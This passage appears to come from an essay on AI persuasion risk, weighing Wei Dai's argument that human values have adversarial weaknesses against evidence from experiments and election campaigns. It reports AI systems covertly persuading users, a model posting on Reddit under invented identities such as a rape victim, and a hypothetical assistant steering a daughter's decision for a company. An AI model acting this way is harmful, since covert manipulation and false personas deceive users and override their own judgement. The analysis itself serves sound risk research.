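Wei Dai has a more fundamental reason to doubt that people can be trained to resist a very strong persuader. Programs that classify images work well on ordinary photographs but fail on adversarial examples, images designed to make the program give the wrong answer, often through changes a person would hardly notice. Dai suspects that human values have a similar weakness. They give sensible answers in familiar situations but may give nearly random ones in unfamiliar ones. An AI that searched through enough moral arguments could then find some that are wrong but extremely convincing. Even a well-meaning AI might come across them while trying to help someone work out what she wants.

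Experiments on vision offer only limited support for the comparison. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people chose between two nearly identical images that researchers had altered to push a neural network's answer in different directions, and the alterations influenced people's choices too. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found less in common between people and networks. For example, a network had classified a picture of a glowing orange curve as a volcano. When people had to choose between "volcano" and other answers that also fitted the picture, such as "lighter" or "missile", they agreed with the network about as often as expected by chance.

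These experiments used images designed to fool networks, so they can't show how badly images designed to fool people would mislead them. They are even weaker evidence of what a moral argument could do.

Another AI safety researcher replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they don't know. People's quick moral reactions may well be unreliable in strange situations, but people should often notice the strangeness and slow down. Explicit reasoning has also worked in fields such as physics and law, which are very unlike the settings in which it evolved. Classifiers, by contrast, can fail on images almost identical to ones they get right.

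Dai accepts that people might eventually reach the right answers with enough time and friendly discussion, but thinks explicit reasoning can go badly wrong before then. He thinks people get some protection from intuition and reasoning checking each other. If the daughter follows a neat argument to its conclusion and feels that something is wrong, she has a reason to stop. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as when an assistant first relieves her guilt and then gives her figures that support the same choice. Dai thinks this check often protects people from other people, but doubts that it would hold against a much stronger persuader.

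Asking other people is a natural safeguard, but it has a similar limit. Adversarial images that fool one network tend to fool others, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. An argument that exploited a weakness most people share might likewise convince the daughter, her brother and her doctor. The brother and the doctor would still be useful, because each knows things about her mother that the assistant doesn't.

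Someone might object that a person's values can't be mistaken, so if the daughter comes to care less about her promise, perhaps that is simply what she now values. Dai answers that a nearly random response to an unfamiliar situation shouldn't count as what someone really values. This seems right if she would have reached a different view after hearing the same arguments in another order. It is harder to apply to a view she still holds months later and can explain, since a successful manipulation might look the same.

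Dai also describes two advantages for the attacker that don't depend on the comparison with images. First, success at manipulation is easy to measure, because the company only has to check whether the daughter signed. Her defender would have to judge whether she signed for good reasons, which is harder, so it has much less feedback to learn from. Second, people who are already certain of their values can tell an AI to block any message that might change those values, but the daughter can't do this without also blocking the arguments she needs to make up her mind.

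The experiments so far neither confirm nor rule out Dai's view. They show that AI can persuade people of false things, but mostly with claims that people could not check during the conversation. In those cases people lacked information, which time and a second source can often supply. Nobody has shown that a wrong moral argument can stay convincing after people have had weeks to examine it.

### Reasons to doubt superhuman persuasion

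Whether such arguments matter depends partly on how persuasive AI can become and whether people will listen to it. AI is already superhuman at persuasion in short text conversations, meaning that it does better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers a much wider range of abilities, including building relationships and influencing whole populations, and puts AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional.

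Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though the conversation costs almost nothing.

Evidence from real campaigns supports him. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters texted. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its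 models described five operations, none of which gained a real audience.

The election results are weaker evidence than the response rate. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an advertisement made with AI is different from a conversation with an AI. A report on operations that OpenAI caught is also little evidence about any that it missed. But if AI could easily change minds on a large scale, campaigns with millions of dollars to spend should have found some sign of it.

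In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant secretly argued with them were more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. These effects were only about 0.12 standard deviations, but the assistant had been told to be subtle, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. The researchers also argue that outside auditors could regularly send an assistant the same questions and compare its replies to detect whether it had started covertly persuading users.

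There may also be a limit to how persuadable people are. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, and that propaganda and advertising usually achieve little as a result. If so, P can't keep doubling. But champion debaters evidently hadn't reached the limit, since AI did better.

Linch gives a reason to think that experiments also underestimate how persuasive AI is. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on arguments like those in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich later let the same model post secretly in the forum itself, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile. Its false identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two measurements used different methods,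 but an experiment without such lies can't measure how much they help. In the more recent essay, Linch adds that an AI would be superhumanly persuasive if it were substantially better than the most gifted politicians and diplomats, even without irresistible arguments or anything like hypnosis.

The sceptics are probably right that most people are in little danger from an AI they have no reason to listen to. Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations with the covertly persuasive assistant, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage economic topics. But the daughter opens her assistant to ask about care homes and keeps talking because she wants an answer. The company doesn't have to win her attention or wait for the subject to come up, so her conversation is more like the single openly persuasive one, which shifted people's views ten times as far.
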